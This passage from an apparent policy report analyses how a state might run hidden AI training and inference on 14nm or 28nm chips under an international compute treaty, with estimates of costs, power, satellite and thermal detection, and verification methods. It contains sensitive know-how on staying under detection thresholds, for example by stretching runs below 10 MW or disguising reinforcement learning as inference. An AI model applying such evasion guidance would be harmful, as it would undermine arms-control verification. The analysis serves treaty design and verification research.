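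Building the factory costs far more. In CSET's model, the capacity to process one wafer a year takes $11,220 of investment at 16nm or 12nm and $8,144 at 28nm, but those figures describe TSMC's very large fabs. SemiAnalysis gives $12 billion for TSMC's Arizona plant, which would process 20,000 wafers a month, and says the first phases of TSMC's 5nm site in Taiwan were four times larger but cost only 40% more. That is $50,000 per wafer of annual capacity in Arizona and $17,500 in Taiwan, although part of the difference reflects American building costs.

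With the same threefold penalty, a fab for 5,000 wafers a month would cost about $2 billion at 14nm and $1.5 billion at 28nm. A 10²⁶ FLOP programme needs only about 2,100 wafers at 14nm, less than two weeks of the fab's output. Building a smaller fab would reduce the cost much less than the capacity, because even a tiny one needs at least one of every kind of tool.

The next table adds design and factory costs, also spread over three years. Wafer prices already include some factory costs, but the double counting is too small to matter.

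| Size of programme (H100-equivalents) | Cost per H100-equivalent-year, 14nm | Cost per H100-equivalent-year, 28nm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 14nm) | $724,000 | $547,000 |
| 16,000 (10²⁶ FLOP) | $53,000 | $58,000 |
| 320,000 (10²⁷ FLOP) | $10,000 | $27,000 |

For a small programme, fixed costs far outweigh all other costs, and the older 28nm process is cheaper than 14nm. At 16,000 H100-equivalents, the two cost about the same. A 14nm programme would have to reach roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents to match the cost of buying H100s, and a 28nm programme would cost more than buying them at any size.

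A state that could divert wafers from an existing 14nm line would avoid the cost of building a factory. At a scale of 16,000 H100-equivalents, each would then cost about $11,000 a year, including design, slightly less than using a purchased H100. The large extra cost in the middle row therefore comes from building a separate factory, with very little from the transistors.

### Whether a government would pay

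CSET has a commercial AI developer in mind when it describes the energy costs of older chips as quickly reaching unaffordable levels. A company running 16,000 H100-equivalents at $53,000 each per year would spend about $650 million a year more than rivals paying $12,100 each for the same computing. It could not recover the difference from customers who were free to go elsewhere.

A government has no such customers, and it would compare the cost with other military spending. Over three years, the 14nm programme in the middle row would cost about $2.5 billion and its 28nm counterpart $2.8 billion. The US aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and the Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. China's official defence budget for 2025 was nearly $250 billion, so the 14nm programme would take about a third of one percent of it each year. Iran spent about $8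 billion on its military in 2024, and the same programme would take a tenth of that each year. That would be a serious sacrifice, but a state might make it for a weapon it valued highly.

Even commercial buyers pay a premium when they can't freely buy NVIDIA's best chips. In early 2024, Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $15,000, according to Epoch AI's data, and had roughly a third of an H100's computing power. That is about $42,000 per H100-equivalent, one and a half times what an H100 cost that year.

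Cost is a stronger barrier to matching the frontier. Computing power equal to 320,000 H100s would cost about $10 billion over three years at 14nm and $26 billion at 28nm, which only a few states could hide in a budget. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of June 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware if recent growth continues. Few governments could match that spending even with the best chips.

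A state with smaller goals would also weigh the hidden fab against smuggling. At three times the 2025 price, 16,000 smuggled H100s would cost about $1.25 billion, half as much as the 14nm programme, and would need no new factory or chip design. The fab makes financial sense only for a state that expects inspectors to trace imported chips or wants a supply nobody else can cut off.

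## Power, cooling and how visible the cluster would be

A state that makes its own chips can avoid inspectors who trace imported ones, but it still has to power and cool its own chips. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the site has to remove. A cluster that needs three times the power for the same computing therefore needs about three times the cooling equipment, much of which usually stands outdoors.

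### From chip watts to site megawatts

A chip's rated power is less than half of what the site draws for it. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group sizes data centres from public evidence, accounts for the difference in two steps. The first multiplies the chips' power by 1.74 to include the rest of the server, the network and other computing equipment, which gives the site's IT power. The multiplier is based on the design of one of NVIDIA's Blackwell racks.

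The second step adds the power needed for cooling, power conversion and lighting. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. It assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and 1.4 for others.

**site power = number of chips × rated power per chip × 1.74 × peak PUE**

A V100 rated at 300 watts thus accounts for 522 watts of IT power and 626 to 731 watts of site power. Matching one H100 takes about eight V100s, which need 5.0 to 5.8 kilowatts of site power. The table shows the same calculation for all the reference chips, using 16-bit speeds.

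| Chip | Chips per H100-equivalent | Chip power (kW) | IT power (kW) | Site power (kW) | H100-equivalents in a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 5nm class | 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5–1.7 | 5,900–6,800 |
| V100-class, 12nm | 7.9 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.0–5.8 | 1,700–2,000 |
| New design, 14nm | 4.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.1–4.8 | 2,100–2,400 |
| New design, 28nm | 16.5 | 6.6 | 11.5 | 14–16 | 620–730 |

As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts (MW) of IT power, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. This closely matches the H100 row, though partly by luck, because the site runs several generations of Google's own chips. Newer hardware needs less power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW of IT power, or 0.8 kilowatts each, which is less than a quarter of what the new 14nm design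 would need.

The figures for the two new designs are the least certain, because nobody has measured such chips. The chip power ranges estimated earlier imply that an H100-equivalent would need 3.4 to 5.4 kilowatts at 14nm and 9 to 21 kilowatts at 28nm. A cluster of many weak chips also needs more network links to do the same amount of computing, which could push the overhead above 1.74.

Counted by 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does, an H100-equivalent of V100s would need about 20 kilowatts.

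### What cooling plant looks like from above

Satellite images show only the outside of a building, so analysts have to infer what is inside. Epoch AI looks for three things that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling as the most important of these and describe how it changes with the size of the site.

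| Site power | Typical cooling plant | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, or large water-cooled chillers | Towers on 43% of buildings over 18,500 m² and 3% of smaller ones |
| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building | Central chillers of all kinds on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
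| 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | On 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of tall towers looks out of place beside it because most buildings with cooling towers are far larger. At 1 MW, the chillers look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, the cluster fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive exterior features.

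The argument about cooling towers is sound but weaker than the percentages suggest. Three percent of smaller buildings have a cooling tower, which is 30,000 in every million. Most of these presumably have a modest rooftop unit, which an analyst can tell apart from a 10 MW array on the ground. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same distinction but don't estimate how many small buildings have the larger kind.

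Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power fairly well from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, uses manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and converts the total into IT power. At one building of Google's Omaha site, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

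Errors can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Its model also doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

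The larger uncertainty about a hidden programme is which chips it uses. A 10 MW site could hold 6,800 H100s, or 28nm chips equivalent to only 620 H100s, an elevenfold difference. An inspector who has seen only the outside of a site should therefore base the upper estimate of its compute on the best chips the state could have obtained, including smuggled ones, and lower it only with evidence about the hardware.

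### The evidence for a 10 MW detection line

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10 MW and above are mostly detectable by satellite if nobody is trying to hide them. They equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents by allowing about 1 kW per H100, which leaves out cooling and part of the other equipment. With the overheads above, 10,000 H100s would need 15 to 17 MW, and a 10 MW site would hold 6,000 to 7,000.

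The 10 MW line is based on a test of Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025), a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed every site below, but there were only four smaller sites, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many larger sites the sample contained.

Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to interpret without a sample size. The true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26% if the sample had ten such sites, or about 3% if it had a hundred.

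The score also doesn't include false alarms, which matter more in a search than in a test. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of 100,000 of them would produce 1,000 false leads.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the line depends on a single analysis using open sources. They add that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

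The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, finds that ordinary satellite photographs are good for tracking data centre construction but poor for finding unknown sites. Even very large halls can look too generic to recognise unless an analyst already knows where to look, and smaller clusters may occupy existing buildings that show none of the usual signs.

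Epoch AI's searches usually start with a lead. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there to a known Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI estimated that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. By that estimate, about half of the world's AI computing was missing from the database, even though most owners have no reason to hide it. The 46% is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and has not searched the whole world.

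The two views may be compatible, because Clymer's result concerns recognising a data centre in an image of the right place, while the Federation's warning concerns choosing which places to examine. An inspector needs to do both, so a data centre above 10 MW should be recognisable on a closer look but could still escape notice.

Imagery is more useful during construction. Data centres typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which gives analysts many chances to see land clearing, foundations, steelwork and cooling units. In April 2025, the developer of a 100 MW site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Photographs taken that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

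Aerial photographs also showed 35 temporary gas turbines at xAI's Colossus, where the company had permits for only 15. It began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Both examples show that overhead images can contradict an owner's account, though analysts already knew where the sites were.

### What older chips change, and what a longer run changes back

Older chips do less computing at a given site size. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 15 to 17 MW. Matching its computing power would take 41 to 48 MW with the new 14nm design, 50 to 58 MW with V100s and about 140 to 160 MW with the 28nm design. All four clusters are above the 10 MW line, but the older-node ones would need several times as much cooling plant, larger electrical connections and probably larger buildings.

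A state can make a run harder to detect by spreading it over more time, since doubling the duration halves the power needed. At 30% utilisation, a year-long run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 5,300 of the new 14nm chips and draw 4.4 to 5.2 MW, about half the detection line. Finishing it in three months would take at least 18 MW. A year-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size the Scher draft would ban, would draw about half a megawatt, no more than many commercial buildings.

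A site just under 10 MW could hold up to 12,000 of the 14nm chips. At that scale, utilisation would probably reach only about 20%, so the cluster would complete about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, compared with 6 × 10²⁵ for H100s at 30% utilisation. Using the older node therefore cuts the largest run possible under 10 MW about fourfold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, better algorithms would offset that reduction in about 15 months.

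Deliberate concealment weakens all the remote methods. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that it could leave clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents undetected, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. At their figure of 1 kW per H100-equivalent, these clusters would draw 10 to 100 MW. The same power would run 14nm chips equal to only about 2,400 to 24,000 H100s. A year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP on that node would take the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s and draw 66 to 77 MW, again assuming 20% utilisation, which is within the range that might be concealed. They warn that the effect of concealment is highly uncertain, so such a site might stay hidden, but their estimate does not establish that it would.

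They also estimate an upper limit for hidden clusters by counting chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips made to the companies that own them, and many of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. This limit doesn't apply to chips from an undeclared fab, because they would never have entered the count. To find a mature-node programme, inspectors would have to rely more on physical detection and on estimates of what the fab could produce.

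### Other sites that draw 10 megawatts

A training cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, while demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. Many other sites also have large, steady loads, including, at 10 MW, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, which are also buildings full of specialised chips. The mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and individual mines reach 500 MW.

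Data centres are also numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Pilz and Heim, who estimate with 70% confidence that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The estimate is probably too low because it misses some company-owned sites and some in China. The same researchers put the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. At that size, data centres are hard to pick out among millions of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

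If an agreement required states to declare their data centres, inspectors would only have to explain the undeclared sites. Suppose a country has 1,000 undeclared sites with steady loads near 10 MW, and inspectors can use satellite images to rule out 95% of the innocent ones. About 50 sites would remain, few enough to examine closely. At 1 MW, there would be far more candidates, and inspectors could rule out a smaller share of them from images.

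Combining power records with satellite images narrows the list more than either would alone. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two as independent, but they are not fully so, because a factory that uses 10 MW around the clock also produces a lot of heat, which makes it likelier than an average building to have cooling towers. The probabilities therefore can't simply be multiplied.

### What each method needs from the inspected state

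*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods a verifier can use alone from those that require access to the suspected state. The table applies the same distinction to finding an unknown cluster.

| Method | What it can reveal | What the inspected state must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Construction, cooling plant, generators and substations | Nothing |
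| Thermal satellite images | Which cooling units and transformers are running | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | The same exterior in much finer detail | Flights over its territory |
| Electricity records | The size and steadiness of a load | Cooperation from its utilities, unless intelligence services get the data |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Sensors close to a suspected site |
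| Whistleblowers | A site's purpose and where its chips came from | Some way for staff to reach inspectors |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Regular access to staff |
| National intelligence | Potentially any of the above | Nothing |

Monitoring methods that don't need the monitored state's permission have the best precedent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that the first few US–Soviet nuclear arms treaties relied entirely on states' own remote monitoring, such as satellites and radar. But an AI cluster can look much like an ordinary data centre, whereas missiles and their launch sites look different from civilian buildings. Scher and Thiergart think satellite photographs are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

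Thermal images could show whether suspicious equipment is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays in a narrow range all day because their chips run constantly. In December 2025, SatVu, which sells thermal images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5-metre resolution (SatVu, 2025). The company says the image distinguishes active chillers and transformers from idle ones (quoted in *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*).

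At that resolution, a 2,000-square-metre building would cover about 160 pixels, enough to separate it from its neighbours. But the Texas mine is one of the largest in the United States, and the seller chose the picture, so it doesn't show how well the method would detect a 10 MW cluster in an industrial district. The Federation of American Scientists leaves thermal imaging to future research.

Electricity records measure power more directly than images do. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of FLOP, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The conversion also depends on the chip. If an inspector assumed that a cluster of 28nm chips used H100s, the FLOP estimate would be more than nine times too high. A state running a secret programme also has little reason to share its electricity records.

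Customs data would be less useful against this kind of programme than against smuggling. Wasil and colleagues note that a state can avoid customs checks on chips by making its own or using older ones. Their point does not cover imports of equipment for the fab.

Human sources can reveal what a building is for, which images of its exterior cannot prove. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images as a less robust supplement. They consider it unclear how effective any of the three layers would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. Intelligence findings are hard for other parties to check, which matters if inspectors have to justify their accusations.

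Money and legal protection can encourage people to come forward. One US programme pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and it paid $83 million to three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. Employees of a secret state programme would face much greater risks and could not count on their own courts to protect them.

The number of people involved makes a mature-node programme easier for a verifier to detect. A small cluster of smuggled chips needs few staff, but a mature-node programme also needs chip designers, software engineers and people to build and run a fab. Dongfang Suanxin had more than 500 employees when it presented the DF1000.

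## Running and fine-tuning models on older-node chips

Many military uses of AI don't need a large training run. A state can download an open-weight model and run it for its analysts or hackers, adapt it with some further training, or put a small model inside a drone. Old transistors slow some of this work much less than they slow pre-training.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt, which may include long documents or the results of earlier actions. All the tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch a parameter from memory and apply it to thousands of them. Arithmetic speed therefore limits prefill, so chips with slower transistors take longer to complete it.

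In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch all the parameters in use again for every token. It also reads a cache of intermediate results from the earlier text, which saves it from processing that text again. For one user and 8-bit parameters, the chip performs about two operations per byte it fetches. A V100 needs 140 operations per byte to stay fully busy and an H100 needs 295, so both spend nearly all of decode waiting for memory. Bandwidth sets the top speed for one user:

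**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An H100 could run it at up to 48 tokens per second, three V100s sharing the work at up to 39, and a DF1000 at up to 91. These limits depend on memory bandwidth and model size, not process node, so an older chip with fast memory can match or beat a newer one.

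ServerNews' *В Китае представлен ИИ-ускоритель DF1000 с памятью 3D DRAM* (2026) reports up to 500 tokens per second for the DF1000 on this model. That is more than five times the limit for one user at 8 bits, so it is probably the total output for several users or chips.

Operators serve many users together. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for everyone's next token, which increases total output with little added time until arithmetic becomes the limit again. A V100 reaches that limit at about 70 users. Each user also adds a separate cache for the chip to read.

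Huawei now makes different chips for prefill and decode. Epoch AI explains that the Ascend 950PR has slower memory and is for prefill, so Huawei can save its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to decode. A 14nm programme with DRAM bonded to its logic would be short of compute rather than fast memory, so it could decode well but would need many chips for prefill.

### Groq's 14nm chip

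The best-documented older-node chip for serving language models came from Groq. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) describes a 725-square-millimetre chip made on a 14nm process, with no external memory. It stores the model's parameters in 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, which Groq (2022) rates at up to 80 TB/s, about 24 times the H100's memory bandwidth.

The chip alternates columns of memory with columns of arithmetic circuits, and data flows past them. Before the model runs, a compiler (the program that turns the model into instructions) works out when each number will reach each circuit. The chip therefore needs no hardware to settle conflicts between competing requests, and instruction control takes up less than 3% of its area. Sixteen links connect it directly to other chips.

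The drawback is that each chip has little memory, so Llama 2 70B, an earlier Meta model of the same size, needs about 300 of them to hold its 8-bit parameters alone. In one demonstration, Groq used 576 chips to generate more than 300 tokens per second for one user, according to The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips*. Groq's chief executive compared this with 10 to 30 tokens per second on a typical GPU system. That comparison overstates Groq's advantage, because operators can also configure GPUs for speed. Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *Groq Inference Tokenomics* that eight H100s can give each user about 280 tokens per second on Mixtral, a smaller open-weight model.

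At Groq's average of 185 watts per chip, 576 chips draw 107 kilowatts, not counting cooling and host computers. Serving one user at 300 tokens per second would take about 355 joules per token. Groq claimed 1 to 3 joules per token, which would require serving 120 to 355 users at once at that speed. The chips can process different users' tokens simultaneously, but all the users' caches have to fit in the remaining memory, about 62 gigabytes. That is enough for roughly 120 short conversations with 16-bit caches, so 3 joules per token is plausible, but 1 joule would require much smaller caches.

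Patel and Nishball estimate that GPUs deliver about ten times more output per dollar of components than the 576-chip system when serving many users. They also count 144 host processors in that system. But the silicon is cheap. If 60% of the dies worked, 576 chips would take 13 or 14 wafers, costing less than $84,000 at under $6,000 each. A hidden fab running at its normal rate could make those wafers in a day or two.

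Software would be a harder problem. Golden and colleagues needed about a year and a half of coordination to run a Llama model on nine Groq racks, and only versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand worked. In their performance estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model, Groq's chips were among the best for decode when communication between chips was assumed to take no time, but not when that time was included.

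The design still proved valuable. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 for roughly $20 billion and hired its core engineers. SamMobile (2026) reports that the successor, Groq 3, uses a 4nm process and has 500 megabytes of memory and 150 TB/s of bandwidth. Both figures are only about double those of the 14nm chip, whereas peak arithmetic speed rose eightfold between the V100 and the H100. ServeTheHome (2026) describes the new chip as a complement to NVIDIA's GPUs, which are strong at prefill but weaker at decode.

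### Serving 1,000 agents

Suppose a state wants to run 1,000 software agents at once, perhaps to search for flaws in a rival's systems, using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

- **Computing.** The model uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, which takes 10¹¹ operations. Doubling that allows for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier text.
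- **Workload.** Each agent writes 20 tokens per second and reads 100 new ones, such as program files and test results.
- **Memory.** The parameters take 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits each. Each agent keeps 50,000 tokens of text in its cache, at 70 kilobytes per token as in DeepSeek-V3, or 3.5 gigabytes.
- **Efficiency.** Chips reach 30% of their peak arithmetic speed and 50% of their peak bandwidth.

To write one token for every agent, the system reads nearly all the parameters and every cache, 5.1 terabytes in total. Doing that 20 times per second requires 102 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A V100 delivers 0.45 TB/s under these assumptions, so decode needs about 230 of them. Their combined memory of 7.4 terabytes is enough to hold all the parameters and caches.

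For prefill, the agents together read 100,000 tokens per second, which takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. A V100 delivers 3.75 × 10¹³, so prefill needs about 530 more V100s.

| Chip | Chips for decode | Chips for prefill | Total | Site power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 32 GB | 230 | 530 | 760 | 480–560 |
| New 14nm design, 32 GB and 1.6 TB/s | 190 | 330 | 520 | 430–510 |
| DF1000 | 30–100 | 130 | 160–230 | 280–670 |
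| H100, 80 GB | 75 | 70 | 145 | 210–250 |

The low DF1000 figure for decode holds only if each chip has about 190 gigabytes of memory. The high figure is based on 64 gigabytes per chip. The new 14nm design and the H100 need extra decode chips because of memory capacity. The calculation adds 20% to the 5.1 terabytes to leave room for other data.

An H100 does arithmetic eight times as fast as a V100, but this job takes only about five times as many V100s as H100s. The V100 cluster would be equivalent to about 96 H100s, six times the cluster size that the Scher draft allows outside monitored sites.

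The amount each agent reads is the least certain input. If each agent read 400 new tokens per second, prefill alone would need more than 2,000 V100s. The decode figures are probably too high, because recent DeepSeek models read only selected parts of their cache.

A state that can accept slower answers needs fewer chips, because a chip can process more tokens in total when it serves each user more slowly. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which replay real coding sessions, NVIDIA's B300 handles 27,113 tokens per second when each user gets 78 tokens per second, but only 3,819, about a seventh as many, when each user gets 219.

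### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of a model using new examples, such as intelligence reports or exploit code. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the six-operations rule. 100 V100s could finish that in 31 hours at 30% utilisation. The Scher draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow almost 240 billion tokens, far more than most fine-tuning needs.

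Memory is a tighter constraint. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, covering the parameter itself, the proposed change to it, and several running averages and high-precision copies. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore need 1.1 terabytes, enough to fill at least 35 V100s. DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 26 terabytes, or 800 V100s.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains two thin matrices for each one, whose product is added to the original as a correction. A square matrix 8,192 numbers wide has 67 million entries. With a rank of 16, the two thin matrices measure 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, and together have 262,144 entries, 1/256 as many. The chips still have to hold the original model, but they need to store the extra data that training requires only for the small matrices. DeepSeek V4 Pro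 at 8 bits would fit on 50 V100s, plus some more for intermediate results.

In *LoRA* (2021), Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced a fine-tuning method and tested it on V100s. Compared with full fine-tuning, it cut the memory needed for GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and raised the speed of each V100 from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second. At that rate, 100 V100s could fine-tune a GPT-3-sized model on more than 370 million tokens a day.

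LoRA's small matrices can absorb only so much new information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even with very small adapters. It took about two-thirds as much computing as full fine-tuning.

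### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes much more computing than fine-tuning on examples, because the model has to generate its own training data. The model attempts each task many times, and a program or another model scores the attempts.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* reports that the post-training that turned V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. That is about 10²³ FLOP at 20% utilisation. Actual utilisation could have been half or twice that, so the run may have been above or below the Scher draft's limit. At 20% utilisation, 1,000 V100s would need about seven weeks to do the same amount of computation.

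| Post-training job | Approximate FLOP | Relative to the 10²³ limit |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 70 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, same model and data | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 10²³ | 100% |
| Grok 4 (2025), if half its computing was reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 times |

The last row is based on xAI's account that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about as much computing as its pre-training. A 10²³ limit therefore doesn't restrict ordinary fine-tuning, but it starts to restrict reinforcement learning at about the scale of R1. At the utilisation that *SLAI T-Rex* reports for further training of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one 384-chip Huawei system available in 2026 would reach the limit in less than two weeks.

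Inference can take up most of the time in reinforcement learning, even though it accounts for a minority of the arithmetic. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If decoding runs at 5% of peak speed and training at 30%, generation takes twice as long as training. Inference's share of the time rises further when the programme discards attempts at problems that are too easy or too hard to be useful for training.

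Reinforcement learning suits weaker chips because those generating the model's attempts at a task don't have to exchange data at every step, so they don't need the fast network that pre-training does. They only need updated parameters from time to time, and with LoRA these can be a small file. In 2025 Prime Intellect used scattered machines connected over the internet to generate attempts for training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. A hidden programme could generate attempts on mature-node chips and use a few smuggled GPUs to update the model.

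Slow chips are less useful for fine-tuning models on long tasks. At 20 tokens per second, an attempt of 50,000 tokens takes 42 minutes. If training needed 1,000 rounds, each waiting for the last to finish, it would take 29 days however many chips it used. Overlapping the rounds would save time, but the model would then learn partly from attempts by older versions of itself.

Inspectors would also find this kind of training harder to recognise. Monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues starts by determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run would appear to be doing inference.

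### Chips inside drones and missiles

A drone or missile has only a few watts to spare for AI and often can't rely on a radio link to a data centre. Its chip mostly runs small models that find and follow objects in camera images. Companies have made suitable chips on mature nodes for a decade, largely for cars and commercial drones.

| Chip | Process | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Power (watts) | Use |
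|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 28nm | 0.1 (16-bit) | about 1 | Obstacle avoidance in DJI's Phantom 4 drone |
| NVIDIA Jetson TX2 | 16nm | 1.3 (16-bit) | 7.5–15 | Skydio drones; Russia's Lancet attack drone |
| Black Sesame A1000 | 16nm | 58 (8-bit) | 18 | Self-driving cars, with up to 16 cameras |
| Tesla's self-driving chip | 14nm | 74 (8-bit) | about 36 | Driver assistance |
| NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier | 12nm | 32 (8-bit) | up to 30 | Robots and industrial machines |

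The A1000 figures come from TechInsights' *Black Sesame HuaShan-2 AI A1000 Digital Floorplan Analysis*. The chip performs 3.2 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, somewhat more than the H100's peak of 2.8, although it uses a much older generation of transistors. Low-power chips don't have to match the speed or fast memory of a data-centre GPU, so the A1000's figure doesn't show that a cluster of them would train models efficiently.

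A compact image detector needs roughly 10 billion operations per picture, or 0.3 trillion operations per second at 30 pictures per second. That is less than a quarter of the TX2's peak. The A1000 could run a much larger detector or process video from several cameras at once. Neither chip could run a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, but following a vehicle for the last kilometre of a flight doesn't require one.

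Some newer weapons use slightly better chips. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a module with an 8nm chip, in Russia's V2U attack drone. Armies will use better chips when they can get them, but the earlier weapons show that they can do without them.

### What armed forces actually buy

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined public purchasing records of the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies from 2020. It identified 97 individual AI chips in 24 contracts. Nearly all were American designs, from NVIDIA, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. CSET found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers.

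Later purchases were small too. In January 2024, Reuters reported on tenders in which one Chinese military body sought three A100s and then a single H100. These records cover only what military units order openly, not secret purchases or computing that an army gets through a university or cloud company. They also mostly predate the large open-weight models that would make a cluster more useful.

For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems recovered in Ukraine. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, many of them common commercial parts. Export controls had not kept such parts out of Russian missiles.

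A negotiator could therefore object that a limit on mature-node AI chips adds little, since a state can do much of this work with ordinary chips. This is largely true for weapons. A wafer holds roughly 230 dies the size of Tesla's, which is about 260 square millimetres. At 80% yield, a million drones with one chip each would need about 5,400 wafers, around a month's output from a small commercial fab. Car makers already buy such chips in large numbers, so a ban that kept the chips from an army would have to cover much of the car industry.

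A limit based on total speed could also cover chips that aren't working together. 546 A1000s match 16 H100s in total 8-bit speed, so a car park full of self-driving cars could exceed the Scher draft's cluster limit if the rules counted every chip in one place. Negotiators could avoid this by counting only chips whose links are fast enough for them to work together on one model.

The objection is weaker for serving a large model to 1,000 agents or repeating R1's reinforcement learning, because both take hundreds of mature-node data-centre chips, each with far more memory than a car or drone chip. A limit covering 28nm to 12nm accelerators would at least force a state to hide those chips or build the cluster from less suitable parts. It would do much less to prevent LoRA fine-tuning, because a few ordinary GPU servers can adapt a 70-billion-parameter model within days.

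## Which tools and materials a hidden 28nm or 14nm fab would need

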